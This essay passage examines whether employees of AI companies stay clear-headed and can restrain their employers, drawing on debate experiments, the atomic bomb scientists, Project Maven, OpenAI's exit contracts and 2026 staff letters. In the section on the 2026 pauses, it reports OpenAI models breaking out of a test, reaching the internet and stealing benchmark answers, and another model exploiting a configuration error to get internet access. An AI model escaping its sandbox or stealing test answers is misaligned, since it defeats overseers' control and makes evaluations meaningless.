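Many people at the companies give frightening estimates of the risk from AI, which is hard to explain if the job makes everyone complacent. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the charity Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, who still leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he considers "ridiculously high".

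Palisade admits that its interviewees aren't representative. It found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are over-represented. The interviews still refute the strongest version of the thesis, that nobody can work at such a company and see a large danger in its product, because even a few clear counterexamples are enough to do so.

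They do much less to refute a weaker version. Safety researchers don't need to believe that AI is safe, because their jobs exist on the assumption that it isn't. But they do need to believe that their own work helps, or that their company is better than whoever would replace it. Nanda says that he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. This is an admirable standard, but it makes his decision to stay depend on one belief, and he has a career and colleagues to lose if he gives that belief up. Practice made the debaters less biased about facts but no less confident in their side's case. Similarly, a safety researcher could estimate the danger of AI accurately for years while consistently overestimating how much her work reduced it.

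A survey designed to detect whether a job influences employees' beliefs should ask questions whose answers could get them fired. It could ask whether the world would be safer if their company closed tomorrow, or whether their own team's work has made any release safer. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind seems aware of this possible influence. When asked whether talk of extinction is marketing, she told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

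### Whether the safeguards work

Advisers recommend that people write down their views before joining, keep friends and savings outside the company, and decide in advance what would make them leave. Nobody appears to have tested these measures on staff at AI companies. Some of the experiments are indirectly relevant, but their results are mixed.

Knowing about the bias is not enough to remove it. Schwardmann and colleagues asked the judges at two of the competitions, who were experienced debaters, to predict how far the two sides' beliefs would diverge. The judges overestimated the effect on beliefs about facts by about a third and were almost exactly right about confidence. Debaters therefore evidently know about the bias, but they still show it. Larger rewards for accuracy did not clearly help either. When the prize for a correct answer rose from 5 to 50 euros, the bias about facts was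 no smaller, and overconfidence fell, but possibly by chance.

The evidence for writing views down early is somewhat better. In the 1995 bargaining experiment, people who read the evidence before learning which side of the lawsuit they were on disagreed much less about a fair settlement than people who learned their side first. The later replication found the same effect at about half the size. So the engineer should study the arguments about a company before she applies, and certainly before she has an offer. Huffman and colleagues found that managers misremember feedback on their past performance in ways that keep them overconfident. A dated record of her views would at least stop her from believing she had always held her current ones.

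Her written estimate can't show why she has changed her mind, though. If she wrote 10% on joining and would now write 4%, she may have learned something or been misled. She could ask a knowledgeable outsider to judge her reasons for the change, as far as confidentiality allows. It is a bad sign if most of her reasons are about how thoughtful her colleagues are.

In the experiments, an hour of hearing the other side did not make debaters less biased towards the side they were defending, but it did reduce the effect of their own politics. Before the debates, they gave facts that suited their political leanings a probability about 4.6 points higher, and afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this happened because many debaters were not defending their own politics. If so, friends who attack the engineer's employer over dinner may only give her practice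 in defending it. She would do better to ask them what they think and listen, or to spend an evening making the case against the company herself.

Savings would make it easier for an employee to resign, which matters if she sees the problem but couldn't otherwise afford to leave. They might also reduce her wish to believe that all is well, but only if they aren't in the company's shares. No experiment shows that savings keep an employee's judgement clear.

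Some direct laboratory evidence supports setting conditions in advance. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways of stopping people from putting more money into a failing product. It helped to have people set a minimum result beforehand, below which they would change course. The students in such experiments had a clear sales figure and nothing to lose by obeying their own rule. An engineer who promised to resign if the company "stopped taking safety seriously" could argue with herself about whether that had happened. A promise to resign if it released a model that had failed a named test would be closer to what the students did, though she would be giving up much more by keeping it.

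An engineer should arrange these precautions before she starts the job. In Akerlof and Dickens's model, workers who have persuaded themselves that the job is safe don't bother with the mask. An engineer who had come to trust her employer completely would likewise see no point in keeping a sceptical friend informed or selling her shares.

Testing whether any of this works would not be expensive. A careers charity could ask 200 people with offers from AI companies to record their estimates and their conditions for leaving, then pick half of them at random to discuss their answers with an outside adviser every six months. After three years it could question everyone again, including those who had turned the offers down and those who had resigned. The companies could not easily prevent the study as long as the charity asked for opinions and not secrets.

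## What employees who stay have changed

Even if the engineer's judgement is still sound after four years at the company, it will make nobody safer unless the company sometimes does what she and her colleagues ask. Employees have been trying to restrain dangerous projects since at least 1945, and their results give her some idea of how likely she is to succeed.

### A test for influence

Companies often act cautiously for reasons of their own, and employees who wanted the same thing may then take the credit. A fair test of employees' influence must therefore check that they asked for something that required the employer to give up money, speed or power, that the employer did it, and that no other cause explains the decision as well. If managers were glad to grant a request, an engineer can infer little from it about how they would respond if she asked them to delay a valuable product.

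When a company makes a change its employees asked for, it is often hard to rule out other causes. Suppose 100 companies suffer the same serious security breach, and 90 of them pause work to investigate. Another 100 suffer the same breach while their staff are petitioning for a pause, and 95 of those companies pause. The petitions made the difference at only about 5 of the 95, although staff at all 95 could say they got what they asked for.

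The test also misses some influence. An engineer who privately talks her manager out of a bad release leaves no public record, so the cases below probably understate what staff achieve. But outsiders usually have only an insider's word for private successes, and insiders have a motive to believe that staying was worthwhile.

### The bomb scientists

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the atomic bomb project, urged the US government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. In the Franck Report, they proposed demonstrating it first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make international control of nuclear weapons harder.

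James Franck, who chaired the group, had set terms before he joined the project, as Carlsmith later did at Anthropic. If the United States came close to having a bomb before any other country, he would be allowed to give his opinion on its use to someone at the highest level of government. He took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and left it with an official. A few days later, four scientists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

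In July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and it reached Stimson's office on 1 August. Truman probably never saw it, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

The Chicago scientists had little to bargain with by then. Reactors in Washington State were already producing plutonium, and other people were assembling the weapons at Los Alamos, so a strike in Chicago would not have delayed the bomb. They could have slowed the project two years earlier, but most of them then feared Germany would get the bomb first.

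They also disagreed about what to ask for. When the laboratory polled 150 of its scientists that July, 46% chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. Some may have meant a harmless explosion, but an official could take the phrase to mean an attack on a city. Another 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States, and 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective.

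After the war, many of the same scientists lobbied Congress and helped put nuclear research under a civilian commission. They could now argue in public, and politicians needed them to explain the new weapon.

### Project Maven and what followed

Google's staff were more successful in 2018. The company had agreed to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, in a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and a few resigned. In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Google published principles for AI that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, though not all military work.

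This case passes the test because staff made a clear request, Google gave up a contract, and Greene reportedly told them that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Journalists and academics also criticised the project, but largely because employees had already objected.

Giving up the contract cost Google little, however. It was reportedly worth at least $9 million, less than 0.01% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, although managers had hoped it would lead to much more. The protest also didn't end Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other suppliers.

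Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them. A year later the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to refuse too, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway, which it claimed protected the same limits, and Google signed one in April 2026. Reporters wrote that Google's agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose". It stated that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful military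 decisions.

A researcher then at Google DeepMind has described trying to prevent this. He reasoned that Google could ignore resignation threats from a hundred ordinary engineers, but perhaps not from one person who would be very hard to replace. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose any deal without firm limits. The researcher avoided a plan that needed several senior people to threaten to leave together, because he thought the company could offer some of them large bonuses to stay, and the others would no longer know who was still committed.

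He also wrote a 25-page proposal that set out contract terms the company could offer the Pentagon and called for a seven-person body to review military work. The body could only advise, but if managers overruled it, they would have to tell the company's AI staff in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, and the researcher says he never received their assessment. More than 600 employees later asked Google's chief executive to refuse classified work altogether. The researcher left after Google signed.

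He concludes that a "seat at the table" does not work, since the effort produced no binding limit. But he cannot know what other people said in private, or what Google would have signed if nobody had objected. Dean publicly supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, and the New York Times reported that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because of such support and the 2018 protests. Staff may therefore have delayed the deal, but they didn't change its terms in a way that binds the Pentagon.

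His account is also evidence about how well insiders judge their employer. He says senior managers kept assuring him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an agreement for all lawful uses. He predicted that they would sign one, based on the company's dependence on government and its record of giving way on smaller matters, both of which an outsider could have looked up.

### The letter that restored a chief executive

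On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

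Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, so staff were not the only cause. But the directors could have resisted investors for longer if the staff had not threatened to leave. They could not have replaced nearly the whole staff at once, and Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. These employees probably had more power than any other group of employees at an AI company has had.

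About 700 OpenAI employees threatened to resign after the board dismissed Sam Altman, but they asked for nothing that would cost the business money. Before the dismissal, investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Directors lost their seats, but the employees' letter protected the company's value and the signers' own savings. Many may have signed out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had behaved badly, but the letter is not evidence that they would threaten to resign over an unsafe model, when winning would make their shares worth less.

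It also weakened OpenAI's board as a safeguard. The board answered to a charity and could overrule investors for the sake of the company's mission. After the dispute, any director who wanted to dismiss the chief executive for recklessness would have known that the staff might side with the chief executive, although the dispute itself was not clearly about safety.

### Rules that staff helped to write

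Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy looks like a better example of inside influence. Safety staff helped to write it, and it committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies.

Governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety practices before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul the next May, 16 companies promised to write safety frameworks. Rivals probably found it easier to copy Anthropic than to start from nothing, but they might have published something similar without its example.

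In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for making weapons, because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached the level at which the company's safety policy required them. Filters that block dangerous questions use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions too. Safety staff had helped to write the policy and ran the tests, and their work led the company to accept this expense. A pause would have been much more expensive, and fear of lawsuits might have led the company to adopt some of the same protections.

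Then, in February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports. There is a reasonable case for the change, since pausing alone might only help less careful rivals. Some of Anthropic's own safety staff may have wanted it, so the removal isn't clear evidence that managers overruled them. But Anthropic withdrew the promise for the circumstances in which it was most likely to have to keep it, when its models are becoming dangerous and its rivals are close behind.

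In the same month Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, even though refusing put a large part of its business at risk. The limits it defended were already in its contract, and its chief executive announced the refusal himself, so its leaders' views explain the decision at least as well as pressure from staff does. An engineer who chooses an employer whose leaders share her view on an issue may see it act as she wanted, even when that hurts its business, without having changed it herself.

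### Pacing the Frontier

By summer 2026, worried employees were no longer a small group. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, had 1,171 signatures by the next day and later had more than 1,300. The signers wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

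Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. But Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that the signers he had talked to wanted the option to pause later rather than a pause now.

The endorsements are also poor evidence that employees persuaded their managers, because many of the signers were managers themselves. Dario Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI almost eight weeks earlier, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Governments and the employees themselves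 did learn from the statement how many people in the industry were worried. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing and hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

People who fear AI disagreed about whether the statement was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately, and its engineers would look foolish for announcing that it could improve commutes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, answered that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. The organisers asked only for preparation, which won over people who did not think it was time to slow down, or who did not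 share any particular view of the danger.

The organisers seem to have gained numbers and famous names by asking for something that required no immediate sacrifice from any company. Even so, only a small minority of employees signed. Figures that Mowshowitz reproduces put the share at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, using headcounts from LinkedIn that may be inaccurate. More senior people signed at a higher rate.

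The government has given the signers little of what they asked for. In September, Trump agreed with Chinese president Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, also quotes Trump saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The agreement followed both the signers' statement and a summer of alarming incidents, so it is hard to say how much the employees contributed.

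### Did staff cause the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI stopped training some of its models twice that year, and Anthropic also paused some work. Nolan wrote in September that both companies had done so "partly in response" to the employees' statement. If she is right, staff won a major concession, so the evidence is worth examining closely.

The first pause followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test, reached the internet and stolen the answers to the benchmark they were being evaluated on. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, a week before the statement appeared. Altman told reporters that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Mowshowitz, writing the day after the statement, mentioned a podcast in which Altman had already described a partial halt. So OpenAI had probably stopped at least some of the work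 before the employees published their statement. Its managers had seen the wording in advance and may have known how many people would sign, but they would almost certainly have recognised that the attack was serious even without the statement.

Nolan's claim is more plausible for the restrictions that continued through August, when the statement was public and managers had to decide how long to wait. But they were also investigating the attack and trying to prevent another. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released.

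The second pause began in September, after one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Condon reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. He mentions pressure from lawmakers and technology experts, but no demand from staff. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the pause.

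The incidents explain both pauses better than staff pressure does. A company that had given in to employees who wanted slower progress would have reason to wait after making its repairs, but OpenAI started again as soon as it thought the repairs were good enough. Employees may still have argued in private for stopping sooner or fixing more, and somebody had to investigate the incidents and design the new protections. Safety and security staff probably made the pauses more useful without causing them.

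Since then, the disagreement inside the companies appears to have sharpened. In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, but others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

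OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back again even if doing so hurt the company. Worried employees want sacrifices like these, but the companies also had to deal with recent attacks and models that were hard to control, so outsiders can't tell what part employees played. Neither company has said it will stop training new models.

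Some people inside and outside the companies want to keep the most powerful models for internal use only. Managers might accept this more readily than a halt, because they could keep using the models for research and perhaps sell products based on them. But restricting models to internal use would do little about a model that escapes during a test, as the one that attacked Hugging Face did. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

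Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, and proposed a measure of AI progress that might help the industry set its pace. Amodei had published a second essay on slowing down, with proposals for legislation and steps that Anthropic had taken by itself. This is close to the voluntary design work that Schulman hoped for, but it came from the companies' leaders. According to Mills, OpenAI's chief scientist was behind its proposal for limits on development.

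### The everyday work of ethics staff

Petitions and public disputes are unusual, and the engineer would spend most of her time on smaller matters. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when technology companies employ people to make their AI products fairer and less harmful. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars.

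Few colleagues were openly hostile. Engineers and product managers mostly said they wanted to help, but then ran out of time. Managers had set launch dates, and an ethics review often came after a team had trained its model, when any change meant rushed work or a delay. One former employee said no vice-president was willing to let her team get in the way of a launch. The interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them while still designing a product.

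Ethics staff also struggled because companies judged teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, which a fairer product might not improve. One intern had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw strong enough evidence. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

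Without formal authority, they had to persuade people. One researcher avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gains influence in much the same way. This approach works well when the safer choice also helps sales, but it gives an engineer no argument when the safer choice is to sell less.

Employees who pressed harder bore the risk themselves. One man who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected to be the one to find a serious fault just before a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it. Ali and colleagues found that such pressure was especially hard on women and members of minorities.

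The study's researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many refused to talk, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst stories may have been too afraid to take part. Most of the work concerned unfair or harmful products, not human extinction, and the interviews took place before AI companies' chief executives began to warn about catastrophe. Managers who fear a catastrophe themselves may listen more carefully. But they still have launch deadlines, and a disaster that hasn't happened is even harder to measure than unfairness.

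### When staff have power

Several things differed between the cases in which staff got what they wanted and those in which they did not.

| Case | Staff's hold over the work | Signers | Cost of agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, 1945 | Very little, since their part was finished | 70 | Delaying a weapon in wartime | Ignored |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Strong, because rivals wanted Google's engineers | About 4,000, or 5% of staff | One small contract and hopes of larger ones | Contract ended, but the policy was later reversed |
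| OpenAI, 2023 | Almost total | More than 90% of staff | Board seats, but no loss to the business | Granted within five days |
| Google letter on classified work, 2026 | Limited | More than 600, under 1% of staff | Military business and the government's goodwill | Refused |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Strong, but nobody threatened to use it | About 4% of staff at three companies | Nothing immediate | Endorsed |

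Scarce skills help only while the employer still needs them. AI researchers are better placed in this respect than the Chicago scientists were, because an AI company always has another model to train. But a threat to stop work, like a refusal to join, will lose force as AI systems take over more of the research.

The number of employees who sign matters less than it might seem. About 5% of Google's staff got what they asked for over Maven, when their demand would cost the company little and it was easy to check whether the company had met it. A vaguer demand would have let managers agree without changing anything. The Google DeepMind researcher's plan to rely on one irreplaceable person might also have worked with hardly any signatures, but it depended entirely on what that person was willing to do.

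Staff succeeded when agreeing cost the company little or protected it, and failed when it meant giving up something large. That is the clearest difference between the five cases, but five cases can't establish a rule, particularly since the government also had more power over Google in 2026 than in 2018. Still, the engineer shouldn't expect a victory like Maven if she asks for a delay to a leading model. If the model would earn $1 billion a month, a one-month delay would cost more than a hundred times the value of the $9 million contract.

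The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could take a stronger step by jointly making the kind of promise that Todd recommends to individuals, which is to stop work if their company releases a model that has failed a named safety test. At Anthropic, the signatories made up nearly a tenth of the staff, about twice the share who signed over Maven. Managers would know exactly what they had to do, and would lose nothing unless a model failed. It isn't clear how many employees would sign such a promise, since some were cautious even about a statement that their employers supported. akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user, copied the list of signatories on its first day, when 267 of the 1,134 had signed anonymously.

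## What leaving and speaking out cost and achieve

When a company refuses to delay a release that an engineer thinks is dangerous, she can keep arguing or resign. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices *voice* and *exit* in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Voice is any attempt to change an organisation by complaining, arguing or protesting. Exit is leaving it, as a customer does by switching to another shop. The engineer can also do both by resigning and telling the public why.

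### When leaving weakens the people who stay

One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though lorries competed with them. As The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* explains, the customers most likely to complain were businesses with cargo to ship, and they quickly switched to lorries. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so the managers hardly minded the lost revenue and no longer heard the complaints. Hirschman thought the same could happen to public schools if the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones. Hirschman (1994) describes voice as "fatally weakened" when the most quality-conscious customers leave.

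An AI company is like the railways if it can easily replace the safety researchers who resign. Their resignations then do the company little harm and remove the people most likely to object.

*Threatening* to leave can make speaking out more effective, but only if managers believe the threat. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a company $50 million, and 20 engineers say they will resign unless it delays. Replacing them would cost $5 million each, or $100 million in total. If a manager thinks there is a 60% chance that they will all resign, he expects refusing to cost $60 million, so he agrees to the delay. But if he knows that they would all forfeit valuable unvested shares by leaving, he may put the chance at 20%, expect refusing to cost only $20 million, and refuse.

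Claire's *The Efficacy of Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* quotes Hirschman's remark that an organisation able to impose a heavy penalty for exit gains "a powerful defense" against the threat of it, and applies the point to gangs and totalitarian groups. Golden handcuffs are a far milder penalty, since an employee who leaves gives up only money, but they weaken her threat to leave in the same way.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reassessment of Hirschman, complicates this by arguing that people who find it hard to leave have more reason to organise, and that leaders learn from their protests what has gone wrong. This implies that leaders are likely to respond when members can leave easily or can't leave at all, but less likely to when leaving is possible but difficult. AI researchers are arguably in that middle position. The most worried can find other work easily enough to leave, but many of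 the others keep quiet because they would lose too much by leaving.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in December 1944. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb.

Rotblat had joined the project because he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first and thought the Allies would need one to deter him. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote in 1985, he recalls a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 where General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally, since thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. He also talked with the physicist Niels Bohr, who expected a nuclear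 arms race after the war. Towards the end of the year, when it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, Rotblat asked to go home to Britain.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he wondered why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were right, and would discuss how to use the bomb only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand alone would harm their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide what to do with the bomb. He was relying partly on conversations from forty years earlier, and having left gave him some reason to think poorly of the motives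 of those who stayed. But he was also hard on himself, and wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if it happened again.

The project's security officers caused Rotblat more trouble than its scientific leaders did. The intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented much of it, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. Officially, Rotblat left because he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. A box with all his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he never got it back. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964.

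Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested its first bomb less than seven months later. He was forbidden to give his reasons, so he could hardly have persuaded colleagues to follow him. The Chicago scientists who stayed and petitioned the president didn't prevent the bombing, so Rotblat probably gave up very little influence by leaving.

Rotblat achieved more afterwards. He moved into medical physics because he wanted to decide for himself how people used his work, and he helped to found an association of British atomic scientists, which sent an exhibition about nuclear energy around the country by train. He and the philosopher Bertrand Russell then helped to start the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Participants have credited the meetings with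 helping to prepare the ground for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, though governments had their own reasons to sign it. Leaving early wasn't necessary for this kind of work, since former colleagues who had stayed at Los Alamos after Rotblat left also took part in Pugwash.

Rotblat's reason for joining made it unusually easy to tell when he should leave. Todd's advice to set conditions for leaving in advance also appears in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*. The post separates "red lines", which would definitely make a person leave, from "red flags", which would make them seriously consider it. Its author's own red flags include losing important sources of criticism. Groves's remark at dinner would have been a red flag for Rotblat, and the end of the German project was a red line. Colleagues who had joined for the same reason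 found new reasons to stay once it no longer applied.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

Rotblat had to hide his reasons for leaving because of wartime secrecy, while OpenAI used contracts to restrict what former staff could say. Until May 2024 it asked departing employees to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. If they refused to sign, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity. It also controlled who could take part in its occasional share sales, so even people who kept their equity might have been unable to sell it.

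Under ordinary golden handcuffs, an employee who leaves before her shares vest gives up pay she hasn't yet earned. OpenAI went much further by threatening to take back pay that people had earned years before. The secrecy also misled outsiders, who could not know whether a former employee kept quiet because she was satisfied or because she had signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and safety research at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He was risking nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), and he said this was about 85% of his family's wealth. Vox reported on the agreements in May, and Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity. Vox then published company documents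 that contained the threat and had Altman's signature on them. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from their non-disparagement promises.

Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, although he could not have known he would when he refused. His refusal helped to free many other people, which makes it probably the clearest case of a single departure changing how an AI company behaves. Journalists also contributed by obtaining the documents, as did current employees, who were angry that the same clause threatened their own savings. Meeting the demand also cost OpenAI very little, since it only had to let people keep shares they already owned.

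In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms, and that the wording had left some people unsure whether they could disclose them. He said the company had never tied the terms to vested equity, had begun removing them from its standard contracts that June, and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. By his account, Anthropic's practice was less coercive than OpenAI's, but he acknowledged it only after an outsider had publicly accused the company of having secret agreements.

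### A right to warn

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained mainly that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking publicly about the risks they saw. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the dangers these employees feared did not yet involve breaking the law.

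The signers asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They wanted companies to tolerate open criticism that revealed no trade secrets. They also asked companies to protect employees who went public with confidential information about risks after every other route had failed. This last request was the most controversial, because a company would have to trust its employees to judge when the other routes had failed.

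Five of the 13 signatories still worked at the companies, and only one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously, probably because they expected speaking openly to harm them. Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, which suggests that signing did not seriously damage his career there.

No leading company adopted all four requests. California later required the largest developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, which is similar to one of the requests. However, the state's legislators had been discussing protection for AI whistleblowers before the letter appeared. The letter may have helped most by identifying a gap in the law that legislators could fill.

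### Leaving for a rival, or leaving the field

The most consequential departure led to the creation of another frontier developer. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. He has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that people who disagree should build their own. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible company since its founding.

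Anthropic's founders gave up their positions at OpenAI but became extremely rich. Their departure had good and bad effects. Other companies adopted policies like Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, perhaps partly because Anthropic had adopted one first. But The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI had hurried to release ChatGPT in 2022 partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, people who left over safety concerns helped start the race that many of them now say they can't escape.

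Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence, resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. The company dissolved the team and later that month set up a safety committee of its board, with Altman as a member. Leike's public criticism may have hastened the committee's creation, but the company was also being criticised over its exit contracts.

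Kokotajlo estimated that by August nearly half of the roughly 30 OpenAI employees who had worked on long-term safety had left. Hirschman feared the same kind of departures from the railways and the schools. But Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks and continued his research there, so the field did not lose him. Moving to a competitor also spared him much of what people usually lose by resigning.

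Two more researchers resigned in February 2026. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter saying that the world was in peril from several connected crises and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He gave no specific examples, and said he hoped to study poetry. Later that month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, so his letter did not make the company visibly more cautious.

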